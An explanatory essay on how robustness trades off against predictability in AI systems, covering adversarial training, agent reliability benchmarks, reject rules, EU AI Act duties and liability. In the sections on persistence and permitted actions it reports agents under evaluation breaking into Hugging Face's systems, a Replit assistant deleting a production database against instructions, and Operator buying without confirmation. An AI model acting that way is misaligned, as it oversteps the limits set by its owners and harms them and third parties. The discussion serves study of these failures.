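In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea on small artificial networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

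Nobody knows the true list of features in a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly in ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few entries in a long learned list of features. Its errors were smaller on the more robust versions of ResNet-18, which is consistent with those versions having less superposition. In the last stage of the network, attacked pictures activated 351 of these features on average, compared with 126 for clean ones. They could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they cannot tell how much of the network's vulnerability to attack comes from superposition.

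Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, repeated the small experiment with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training discarded exactly the 70 weak features at all four tested levels of sparsity (how rarely features are active), while ordinary training kept every feature at two of those levels. The result fits the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, but the set-up made it likely, because no weak feature could exceed 0.2 and the attack could change an input by a total of about 1, enough to erase a weak feature several times over.

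Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also increase superposition. They count *effective features* with a formula based on entropy:

F = exp(H)

H is the entropy, in natural logarithms, of the features' shares of a layer's total activity, measured with a sparse autoencoder. Eight equally active features count as eight. If one feature has 90% of the activity and ten others have 1% each, the eleven count as only 1.7. The amount of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons.

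Whether adversarial training raised or lowered the number of effective features depended on how hard the task was for the size of the network. The count rose to as much as double in tasks with two categories and fell by up to 60% in tasks with ten. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their effective features, while the number in the deepest layers increased up to fourfold. Bereska and colleagues advise using the measure only for comparisons, because the autoencoder's training affects the count.

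The two findings for ResNet-18 may be compatible. Gorton and Lewis used versions trained on ImageNet, whose 1,000 categories are a lot for a network of that size to learn, and Bereska and colleagues would expect features to disappear under those conditions. But the two studies also used different measures, and nobody has yet applied both to the same networks.

If Bereska and colleagues are right, enlarging a network to make it robust also makes adversarial training more likely to add features. The added features might still be readable. Bereska and colleagues suggest that richer features, closer to human perception, may replace shortcuts that people cannot interpret, but they did not measure readability.

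### Whether failures become easier to foresee

Even a network with readable features can fail in unexpected conditions, and making it robust may contribute to this. In *Complexity and Robustness* (2002), Jean Carlson and John Doyle argue that much of the complexity of engineered and biological systems, such as aircraft and cells, exists to protect them from common disturbances. They also argue that each safeguard adds parts and connections, which can fail in new ways that are rarer but sometimes worse. An airbag, for example, protects a driver in a crash but could also go off on an empty road.

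In one of their models, a planner places firebreaks in a forest to save as much timber as possible. The best plan puts many firebreaks where sparks usually fall and few elsewhere. Fires then do little damage in most years, but if the sparks start to fall somewhere else, a single fire can destroy much of the forest.

The argument applies most directly to robustness that comes from added parts, such as a backup camera and the software that decides when to use it. Bayram and Ahmed similarly warn that complicated error handling can make highly robust systems harder to maintain, although they expect modular design and automation to help. Adversarial training changes the model's parameters rather than adding a separate safeguard, and in the examples above it often removed a dependence on weak clues. The forest is still a useful comparison because adversarial training also prepares a system for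 one set of disturbances and may leave it exposed to others.

A picture combines *low frequencies*, the gradual changes in brightness across large areas, with *high frequencies*, the fine detail. Random noise mostly affects the high frequencies, while fog and altered contrast mostly affect the low ones. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that adversarial training made image classifiers more robust to noise and many kinds of blur, but less robust to fog and altered contrast. Under the most severe change in contrast, it reduced accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%.

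The likely reason is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail, so it depends more on an image's low frequencies, the gradual changes across the image that fog and contrast disturb. Adding another disturbance to the training data doesn't easily solve the problem. According to *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021), randomly altering the low frequencies during training did not make networks robust to such changes and made them perform worse in fog.

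An engineer who knows about this trade-off can predict that her robust classifier will probably do worse in fog, though not by how much. Someone who knows only that the classifier "is robust" would probably expect it to do better. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) proposes a way to measure which frequencies a trained network is most sensitive to, which might help the engineer find such weaknesses before she uses the classifier.

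Whether robust training makes failures more predictable also depends on how often the disturbance occurs. In the task with 10,000 weak clues, suppose an observer cannot tell which inputs an attacker has altered. If the attacker alters half of them, the ordinary classifier is right about half the time, and the observer's best forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.25. For the robust classifier, the score is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. If nobody attacks, the score for the ordinary classifier is about 0.001, so it is easier to forecast than the robust one. The robust classifier is easier to forecast only when the attacker alters between about 5% and 95% of inputs.

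For real networks, Jensen and colleagues report that human operators can find it extremely difficult to foresee which changes will harm a learned system's performance. Their observation is about learned systems in general, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training helps. Good scores on ordinary tests don't settle that either, as the experiment with 50 copies of ResNet-50 showed.

A direct test would be to show people the features of a robust network and an ordinary one, then ask them to predict which altered pictures each network will get wrong. For example, someone who sees that a network recognises dogs by their outline might guess that it will miss a dog in fog. The test would also need a comparison group who saw only the networks' past scores, since those might be enough to make the same predictions.

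## What repeated runs of AI agents show

An *AI agent* is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a booking database. It chooses an action, reads the tool's output and chooses again until it marks the task as finished. Unlike an image classifier, which gives one answer per picture, an agent takes a path that researchers can record. They can see how much the path varies by giving the agent the same task several times, and how well the result holds up by adding disturbances. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did both with the same 15 models in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*.

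### Fifteen models and two sets of tasks

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between early 2024 and May 2026. Rabanser and colleagues tested the agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's questions take several steps to answer, such as searching the web, reading a spreadsheet and running a calculation, and each has one correct answer. The researchers used only the 165 questions in its validation set. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database, and it succeeds only if the database ends in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

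Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, although outputs can still differ because rounding varies with the load on the server. Users cannot set the temperature of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so these models ran at their default settings. Their consistency is therefore not strictly comparable with that of the other models.

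The team then repeated the tasks with three kinds of disturbance:

- **Faults.** A program around the agent's tools made each call fail with probability 0.2, most often with a timeout or a server error.
- **Rewording.** Another language model rewrote each instruction in five ways, with the typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments that real users produce.
- **Changed interfaces.** The tools returned the same information under different field names and in different formats, for instance "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".

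The robustness score for each disturbance is

R = min( accuracy with the disturbance / normal accuracy, 1 )

The ratio discussed earlier is 0.95 for an agent whose accuracy falls from 60% to 57%. This measure can favour a poor agent. According to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, that small model from 2024 scores 1.00 for both faults and rewording, although it completed only 20.5% of the tasks.

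### Scores for the result and the path

*Outcome consistency* measures whether an agent succeeds or fails every time. If it succeeds in a share p̂ of its runs on a task, its score for that task is

(2p̂ − 1)²

An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The researchers average these scores over all tasks. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks therefore scores 1, while one with a 60% chance on every task would score about 0.23 on average.

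An earlier version of the study gave a score of zero to every task on which the five runs did not all agree. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's results website, uses the corrected formula. The team also stopped agents from finding the GAIA answers in a stored file or on public websites, so the study's older figures are not comparable with the current ones.

Two further scores compare the paths of each pair of runs. One looks only at how often the agent used each type of action. Let p and q be the action frequencies in two runs, and let H be entropy. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between them is

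JSD(p, q) = H( (p + q)/2 ) − ( H(p) + H(q) )/2

and the score is 1 − JSD. Suppose half the actions in one run are searches and half are page views, while half the actions in the other are searches and half are calculations. Each run has one bit of entropy and their average has 1.5 bits, so the divergence is 0.5 and the score is 0.5.

The other score depends on order. It is calculated by taking the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence and subtracting the result from 1. Suppose one run consists of search, open, calculate and answer, and another of open, search, calculate and answer. Each step occurs equally often in both runs, so they score 1 on frequencies. Turning one sequence into the other takes two replacements, and each sequence has four steps, so the runs score 0.5 on order.

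These two scores, which Rabanser and colleagues call *trajectory consistency*, come closest to predictability of the path as defined here. If an agent's runs resemble one another, someone who has watched four can guess the fifth well. The researchers instead use "predictability" to mean whether an agent's confidence matches its success. After each task, they ask the agent how sure it is, from 0 to 100, that it succeeded. They then subtract the Brier score of its replies from 1. Because the agent has already finished the task, its reply may help a user decide whether to check the work, but it is not a forecast of the path or the result.

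Many models' confidence was a poor warning of failure, even when they gave it after the task. Averaged over the two benchmarks, nine of the 15 models scored below 0.75, the score an agent would get by always replying "50".

### Steady results and varying paths

Faults did little harm to most models. On the GAIA page of Princeton's *Benchmark*, 14 of the 15 models score at least 0.95 for faults, and ten of them score 1.00. The other model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scores 0.62, which means its accuracy fell from 33% to about 21%. Every model scores at least 0.91 for changed interfaces, but scores for rewording range from 0.66 to 1.00.

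The scores for faults may flatter the agents. In the published outline of the test program, the program itself tries to recover from a fault before the agent sees an error. It makes up to three attempts, which succeed with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The chance that a call still fails is then

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

With this built-in recovery, an agent that makes ten calls would meet an error in about 19% of its tasks, compared with 89% without it. Rabanser and colleagues describe the retries as the agent's own, but if the program they ran matches the outline, much of the measured robustness comes from the test software. They acknowledge that their faults and interface changes cover only some of the disruptions agents meet in practice.

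The contrast between faults and rewording may also arise because an agent gets an error message after a timeout but not after misreading a badly worded question. It may then answer the wrong question without detecting the mistake. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording does more harm on GAIA because a slight misreading can lead to a different web search, which affects every later step. On τ-bench, only a few actions are valid, so a reworded request tends to lead to the same ones.

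All 15 models were more consistent across runs in how often they took each action than in the order of their actions. Averaged over the models and both benchmarks, the consistency scores were 0.84 for frequency and 0.70 for order. On GAIA alone, the order score averaged 0.67, so turning one run into another typically meant changing about a third of its steps. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents reliably choose similar actions but vary when they take them.

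Part of that finding follows from the formulas. Any edits that make two sequences identical also make their action counts identical, and the frequency score of two runs can never be lower than their order score. So only the size of the gap between the scores is evidence about agents. Swapping two harmless steps widens that gap as much as a real change of plan does.

The results depend on the task as well as the model. The table combines the GAIA figures with those from Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the Claude 3 Haiku page.

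| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Faults | Rewording | Action frequencies | Action order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.2, GAIA | 33.2% | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | 12.9% | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
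| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 20.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

On GAIA, GPT-5.5 had the least steady paths of all 15 models but lost no accuracy to faults. On τ-bench, it also lost none, and its paths were far steadier. How predictable an agent's path is can therefore depend on what it is working on. The τ-bench figures are less precise, though, because they come from only 26 tasks, so each task counts for nearly 4%.

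Resource use also varied between runs. Rabanser and colleagues measure the spread in cost, duration and similar quantities as the standard deviation divided by the average, and convert this spread x into a score, exp(−x). The GAIA scores range from 0.54 to 0.77, which corresponds to standard deviations of roughly 62% to 26% of the average. For most models the spread grew on harder questions, and Gemini and many Claude models took many more actions on them, but robustness showed no clear relation to difficulty.

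### Why smaller models can look steadier

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways of solving a task, which makes its runs vary more. They did not test this, which would require counting the different successful paths each model finds for the same task.

The small models' outcomes are consistent partly because these models keep failing the same questions. Claude 3 Haiku had an outcome consistency of 0.84 on GAIA, tied for the highest on the list with a model that answered 79.2% of the questions correctly. Haiku's score was high mostly because it got the same questions wrong every time. The formula records only success or failure, so five different wrong answers to a question count as perfectly consistent. Haiku's paths were not especially steady, as the table shows.

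The temperature settings may explain some of the rest. Six of the 15 models, including several of the most capable, are reasoning models, and their default settings may have added random variation that the researchers removed from the other models.

### Whether robustness and steady paths go together

Across all 15 models on the tracker, the correlation between the robustness score and the average of the two trajectory consistency scores is about 0.09, calculated from Princeton's published, rounded figures. If robustness required varied paths, the more robust models might have lower trajectory consistency. The most robust model, with a score of 0.99, has consistency scores of 0.86 for frequencies and 0.75 for order. The least robust, with 0.84, has consistency scores of 0.88 and 0.76.

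On GAIA alone, the correlation is about 0.37, which would mean that more robust models take slightly steadier paths. But with 15 models, a correlation below about 0.51 could easily be due to chance. Without GPT-5.2, which has poor robustness and unsteady paths, the GAIA correlation drops to about 0.2.

These figures show no sign of a conflict, but they are weak evidence against one. Most robustness scores are close to the maximum, so there is little variation to compare with other scores. Several models come from the same family, so the 15 models are not independent cases. More importantly, the path scores come from runs without added disturbances, while the argument from Ashby's law concerns how a system's actions change when conditions change. For the disturbed runs, the study reports only accuracy.

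Rabanser and colleagues say in an appendix that an agent that explores several paths may cope better with unexpected obstacles than one with a rigid plan, and they let users drop trajectory consistency from the overall score where such flexibility is welcome. They leave open, as a question for future research, whether making agents more robust through cautious behaviour reduces consistency by adding points at which a run can branch.

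### Other measurements from 2026

Several other groups have repeated agent runs, and most report steadier results. *ContractBench* (2026) compared three runs for each of 733 combinations of model and task. All three runs had the same result in 86.6% of the combinations. If each run either passed or failed, that would be an outcome consistency of about 0.88 on the scale of Rabanser and colleagues, whose 15 models scored 0.55 to 0.87. The comparison slightly favors *ContractBench*, because three runs are more likely than five to agree by chance. *ContractBench* also removed many sources of variation by using a simulated clock, fixed random seeds and temperature zero. Eight timing-sensitive tasks accounted for most of the remaining variation.

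Average results vary even less between runs. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, the success rate over three complete runs had a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), one agent's results on operations research problems, such as planning and scheduling, differed across three runs with the same setup, but in every run it did much better on the easy problems than on the others.

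A steady average can hide individual tasks that succeed on one run and fail on the next, although the spread between runs sometimes limits how many there can be. *MemCode* (2026) reports six runs of a system that answers questions from a long memory of conversations, with about 78% of answers correct. The best and worst runs differed by 13 questions out of 1,540, or 0.84 percentage points. If every question had an independent 78% chance of success on each run, the best and worst runs would typically have differed by about 2.7 points. Most questions must therefore have had the same result nearly every time.

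*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes the path, which these figures do not, using 19 office tasks such as finding an email and then scheduling a meeting with its sender. It reports a pattern in which two runs use the same tools in the same order but pass them different values. For example, both runs might search the calendar and then book a meeting, but one books it for ten o'clock and the other for two. A score that compares only types of action would rate these paths as identical, so the path scores of Rabanser and colleagues may miss differences that matter to the user.

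The opposite error is to count two actions as different when they mean the same thing but are worded differently. To address this, *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) proposes a measure that compares what the actions mean and how far the runs diverge afterwards. The paper also points out that small differences in what a tool returns can send two runs along different paths, even when the model always picks its most likely next word. Two search results listed in a different order might be enough.

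### Retries and fallbacks

Engineers often make an agent robust by adding instructions that change its path. A *retry* repeats a failed action, and a *fallback* replaces it with another way of doing the same job. Rabanser and colleagues describe a research assistant that, when its search fails, waits and tries again, then switches to another search engine, and finally notes in its report that one source was unavailable.

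Suppose a tool call fails 20% of the time, independently of earlier attempts, and the agent may retry up to three times.

| | No retries | Up to three retries |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a call fails in the end | 20% | 0.16% |
| Chance that ten calls all succeed | 11% | 98% |
| Entropy of the call's result | 0.72 bits | 0.02 bits |
| Entropy of the number of attempts | 0 bits | 0.90 bits |

The result becomes more predictable and the path less so, as with Ashby's ferry. An observer who sees the error message and knows the rule can predict the next attempt exactly. Someone planning the week's work can't predict each attempt, but knows that each call will take at most four attempts and about 1.25 on average, which is enough for a budget.

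Even this orderly behaviour lowers an agent's path scores. Suppose an agent usually searches, opens, calculates and answers, but on one run has to search twice. Compared with a usual run, that run scores 0.8 on order and 0.98 on frequencies. If the agent instead turns to a second search engine, and the log records that as a different action, the scores are 0.8 and 0.89. An agent that follows a fixed rule perfectly would therefore score lower on trajectory consistency whenever faults occurred at different moments. To separate the agent's own variation from its response to faults, researchers would have to repeat each task with the same fault at the same step, and then with the fault at different steps.

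Retries can also cause unintended results. If an airline's system completes a booking but the confirmation times out, an agent that tries again may book a second seat. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, list unlimited retries among the ways an agent can fail even when each step looks plausible.

### Persistence by a route nobody intended

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were still working on their assignment, but in a way nobody had intended. OpenAI examined the incident in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

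Such agents are better described as persistent than robust. Obstacles did not stop them, but robustness means avoiding unintended results, and breaking into another company's systems is an unintended result whether or not they complete the assignment. They would count as robust only if success were measured by the completed assignment alone, ignoring everything they did along the way.

Pan and colleagues classify similar cases, in which agents under evaluation got past their containment and affected real systems, partly as failures of the checks that should stop an agent and partly as violations of what it had permission to do. That distinction also applies to ordinary retries and fallbacks. When a request times out, the owner usually wants the agent to try another way. But a refused permission is a limit that someone has set, and an agent that treats it as another fault will look for a way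 around it. Rabanser and colleagues tested only harmless faults, such as timeouts and garbled replies, so a high score on their test does not show whether the agent would stop when it should.

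## Which parts of a system's behaviour need to be predictable

Whether a hard-to-predict path is a problem depends on what people need to know before they use a system. Some AI researchers think people need only predict whether the outcome will be acceptable. Safety engineers and auditors also want the steps to be repeatable. In the debate on autonomous weapons, humanitarian organisations argue that whoever launches a weapon must be able to foresee its effects where it is used.

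### Forecasting only the outcome

Zhou and colleagues argue that predicting every step of a general-purpose AI system is impractical and may defeat the purpose of using one, since people often want output they could not have produced themselves. In one example, a client asks a language model for a marketing speech and hopes for original wording. The client needs to predict only whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offensive remarks and persuade customers to buy.

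They also think that making such a system work on every input may be unrealistic, and that forecasting where it works is a more practical goal.

This position depends on how the owner defines an acceptable outcome. Zhou and colleagues accept any measurable indicator, including safety. The owner of a delivery car can therefore rule out short cuts through a pedestrian precinct, but only if she thinks of them in advance.

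### Repeating the steps

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors require predictable behaviour as well as a good success rate. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires flight-critical software to run deterministically, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets mandatory response times for digital computers in reactors. In such fields, wide variation in individual outcomes is a problem even if the average is acceptable.

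If an autopilot's software is deterministic, a test on the ground shows how it will respond to the same sensor readings and internal state in the air. But the autopilot makes many corrections in gusty air and few in still air, and the pilot cannot foresee each one. The engineers have fixed the rule that connects conditions to actions, so the actions can still vary with the conditions, as Ashby's law requires.

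Auditors have a different reason for wanting repeatable steps. Rabanser and colleagues note that varying action sequences make it harder to check whether an agent complies with rules. Suppose an agent skips a required identity check in 1% of cases, and an auditor examines 20 cases at random. Her chance of finding at least one omission is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

She would need to examine about 300 cases to have a 95% chance. If a conventional program followed the same steps every time, she could tell from a single case whether the check was there.

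Rabanser and colleagues consider repeatable paths less desirable for open-ended creative work, so they would probably agree with Zhou and colleagues about the marketing speech.

### Foreseeing effects where a weapon is used

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The user activates it with a general description of a target, such as a certain radar signal, and it attacks whatever matches. The user does not know which object it will strike, or exactly when and where. Even if 98% of its past attacks hit the intended kind of target, the user cannot tell from that record whether civilians will be near the next one.

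The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) separates reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is whether people can know how it will perform in a particular circumstance. It also distinguishes knowing how a system does its task from knowing the outcome. The ICRC considers all autonomous weapons somewhat unpredictable in their outcomes, because events in the surroundings trigger the weapon. Machine learning can make the process unpredictable too. The ICRC regards predictability as essential for complying with the laws of war and protecting civilians.

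The ICRC suggests limiting a weapon's task, targets, surroundings, area and time of operation. In 2019 most autonomous weapons already had such limits. They mainly defended ships, bases or territory against incoming missiles and other projectiles, usually for short periods and with a person able to intervene. These limits work even if the software stays the same, because a weapon that is active for ten minutes at sea will encounter fewer unexpected objects than one that spends a day over a town. The ICRC still doubts that autonomous weapons could be used lawfully outside very narrow scenarios and simple environments. Holland Michel similarly asks what level of predictability is appropriate for each use of a weapon, rather than for the weapon in general.

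A more recent analysis favours testing over a ban. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, plots AI systems by how much harm they could do and how non-deterministic they are. A robot vacuum cleaner that changes direction with no apparent logic is harmless and still cleans the whole floor. Weapons that use generative AI rank high on both scales. Cummings considers a ban impractical because the same AI can run household devices and plan routes for airliners.

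Cummings bases her case for physical testing on self-driving car crashes in California in 2023. Half of them probably happened because a car braked for an obstacle that did not exist and the vehicle behind ran into it. Another third followed unexpected actions by other people. According to Cummings, developers had not anticipated either kind of crash before the cars were on real roads. They had anticipated missed obstacles and planning mistakes, which caused the remaining 17%. Her case against generative AI is more dated, since part of it comes from tests of GPT-4, a 2023 model.

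A soldier could not foresee what even a deterministic weapon would attack without knowing what its sensors will detect, although Cummings describes deterministic systems as completely predictable. The ICRC's limits on where and when a weapon can be used address this problem.

### Turning away uncertain cases

An owner can limit surprises without changing the system by using it only where she can forecast success. Zhou and colleagues call the conditions under which a system is predicted to work acceptably its *validity envelope*. In the notation used earlier for unpredictability, it is the largest part of the distribution E for which

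average predicted validity ≥ ω

𝔼[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ] ≤ σ

Here ω is the lowest acceptable validity and σ is the largest acceptable forecasting error. The limit on error is necessary because the validity in the upper line is only a prediction. A predictor that gave every attempt a 100% chance of success would always satisfy that line. But if the system were right 80% of the time, the predictor's Brier score would be 0.20, which exceeds a σ of 0.03.

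The owner applies the envelope through a *reject rule*, which sends an input to the system only if its predicted chance of success is high enough. Suppose a program reads the totals on photographed receipts and is right on 80% of them. A reject rule accepts 70% of the receipts, and the program is right on 97% of those. For 1,000 receipts, the numbers are:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
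| Accepted | 679 | 21 | 700 |
| Rejected | 121 | 179 | 300 |
| All receipts | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The rule prevents 179 of the 200 errors. Forecasting a 97% chance of success for each accepted receipt gives an expected Brier score of about 0.03, compared with 0.16 for forecasting 80% for every receipt. But the rule lowers coverage, because a clerk has to read 300 receipts, including 121 that the program would have read correctly. At two minutes each, that takes ten hours.

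Zhou and colleagues report a more lenient rule for GPT-3 on the data-reformatting task described earlier, which rejected only tasks with a predicted chance of success below 1%. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. Accuracy was 69.2% on the accepted tasks, compared with 55.2% on all tasks. By these figures, the rule accepted about 79% of the tasks. A higher threshold would have improved accuracy but rejected more correct answers.

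The check can also come after the system has produced its output. Zhou and colleagues consider this easier, especially for judging whether the output is safe. But this may be too late for an agent that acts on the world, because the agent may already have sent a payment.

A reject rule depends on its predictor, which can be wrong when conditions change. If the shops switch to shiny paper that reflects the camera flash, the predictor may keep accepting receipts that the program can no longer read. The crashes that Cummings describes show how easily developers can overlook such a condition. Making the program more robust helps because it can then read more kinds of receipt, so the rule can accept more of them.

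### Limiting the permitted actions

An owner can also forbid certain actions and leave the system free to choose among the rest. For example, she might let a delivery car use any road on an approved list.

A system that is allowed fewer actions is usually less robust. Suppose four roads lead to a customer, each is closed on 10% of days independently of the others, and a car has up-to-date information about which are open. If the car may use all four, it fails to reach the customer on 0.01% of days. This rises to 1% if it may use only two roads and 10% if it may use only one.

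A written instruction may not be enough to enforce such a limit. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Operator, an OpenAI agent, made a purchase without the required confirmation from the user. If the Replit assistant's database account had lacked permission to delete, the assistant could not have deleted the database through that account, whatever the model's output.

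Rabanser and colleagues leave violations of such limits out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely on 99% of tasks and causes a catastrophe on the other 1%. If that agent did 1,000 tasks a day, it would cause about ten catastrophes daily.

### Logs and simpler policies

After an agent makes a mistake, its owner can read a log of each step to see which path it took and whether it skipped a check, but the log doesn't show what the agent will do tomorrow. Engineers can use many logs of successes and failures to train a predictor for a reject rule, but the benefit then comes from the predictor. A log of visible actions also leaves out most of the internal processing that led to them.

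Simpler policies can make a system's path easier to predict, but they may earn less reward, as the policies with tight information budgets did. Simplicity also doesn't always make success predictable: the complaint router was a simple program, but its successes were still hard to predict.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery. The National Law Review reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and that the earlier date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* list delays in preparing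 technical standards among the reasons for the change.

Article 15, which contains the robustness requirements described earlier, also requires providers to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. According to the text on the European Commission's website, providers of systems that keep learning after sale must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Recital 75, an explanatory passage reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, connects robustness with preventing "harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour" and suggests mechanisms that let a system interrupt its operation safely.

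The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, detect "unexpected performance", override its output and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. According to the ICRC, a stop button is useful only if the operator knows what is happening, has enough time to react and has a working link to the machine.

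*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the match.

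These three articles concern a system's level of performance, people's ability to notice and stop unexpected behaviour, and the record the system leaves. None of them requires anyone to be able to foresee the system's path, or requires the system to take the same path twice. Article 14 comes nearest to prescribing a step. It forbids acting on a remote biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. But people do this confirmation after the system has produced its match.

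### Proving fault

Unpredictability can make it harder for an injured person to get compensation. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, compare what a victim has to prove under different kinds of law. Suppose a delivery drone drops a parcel on a passer-by:

- **Fault-based liability.** She has to prove that someone was negligent, or meant to cause the harm, and that this conduct caused it.
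- **Product liability.** She has to prove that the drone was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.
- **Strict liability.** She has to prove only that a risk for which the defendant is responsible led to the harm.

A court is unlikely to find a defendant negligent if he could not reasonably have foreseen and prevented the harm. The maker of a delivery drone might therefore argue that nobody could have predicted what it did. Zhou and colleagues would ask whether any available, diligent method could have predicted the harm, rather than whether the designers did. By that standard, a maker who had skipped an obvious test could not use his ignorance as a defence. It also matters how precisely the maker had to foresee the harm. He could have known that a loose parcel might hit someone, even if he could hardly have known which street the drone would be over.

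Proving the cause is difficult too, because an expert may be unable to reproduce the accident. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that some models have an internal state that changes over time, so the same input can later produce a different output. In others, a barely visible change in the input can alter the output abruptly. The expert would therefore need technical documentation and logs of the inputs, outputs and internal states from the minutes around the accident. Even with these, she might be unable to explain why the model produced the output. If the drone kept learning after its sale, the victim may also struggle to show that the drone was already defective when it left the maker.

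Before the EU adopted the AI Act, Fernández Llorca and colleagues worked through hypothetical accidents with cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education. They identified obstacles to proof but did not measure how often real claims fail because of them. Legal scholars have proposed making the defendant disprove fault or defect, or extending strict liability. Under strict liability, the victim of a drone accident would not have to show that anyone could have foreseen the drone's behaviour.

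### A spam filter and a refund agent

For a spam filter, forecasting the outcome is enough. Its user wants to know how often it will hide a genuine message, and perhaps which kinds of message it gets wrong. She has no reason to care whether the filter examines the sender or the wording first, and she wouldn't notice if the provider replaced it with a model that worked differently but gave the same labels. A reject rule could put doubtful messages in a separate folder, but she would then have to look through them. Making the filter's decisions easier to predict could do harm, because spammers could use those predictions to write messages that get through.

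When a customer-service agent issues refunds, its steps need to be predictable as well as its results, because the steps have effects of their own. Suppose the agent has to find the order, check the customer's identity, confirm that the parcel came back, pay the refund and send an email. An agent that pays before checking identity gets the same result as a careful one if the customer is honest, but if the customer is an impostor, the money is gone before the check. An agent might also read a stranger's address while issuing a correct refund, and someone who looked only at the refund would not find out.

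The shop still does not need to predict the whole sequence. Five steps can occur in 5!, or 120, sequences. If the order search and the two checks must come before the payment, and the email after it, only 3!, or six, sequences remain. If all sequences were equally likely, the uncertainty about the path would fall from 6.9 bits to 2.6. The remaining uncertainty is only about the sequence of the search and the two checks, which makes no difference to the customer or the shop. Leaving that sequence open also lets the agent check the customer's identity while it waits for a slow parcel-tracking service.

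The payment software can enforce this rule by refusing to pay until it has a record of all three earlier steps. An auditor then needs to test the payment software thoroughly, rather than search hundreds of conversations for a missing check. But if the tracking service is down all day, the rule blocks every refund, including those the shop owes, unless an employee approves them. An agent without the rule might have accepted a photo of the posting receipt instead, so honest customers would have been refunded on time, though a dishonest one could have sent a forged receipt.
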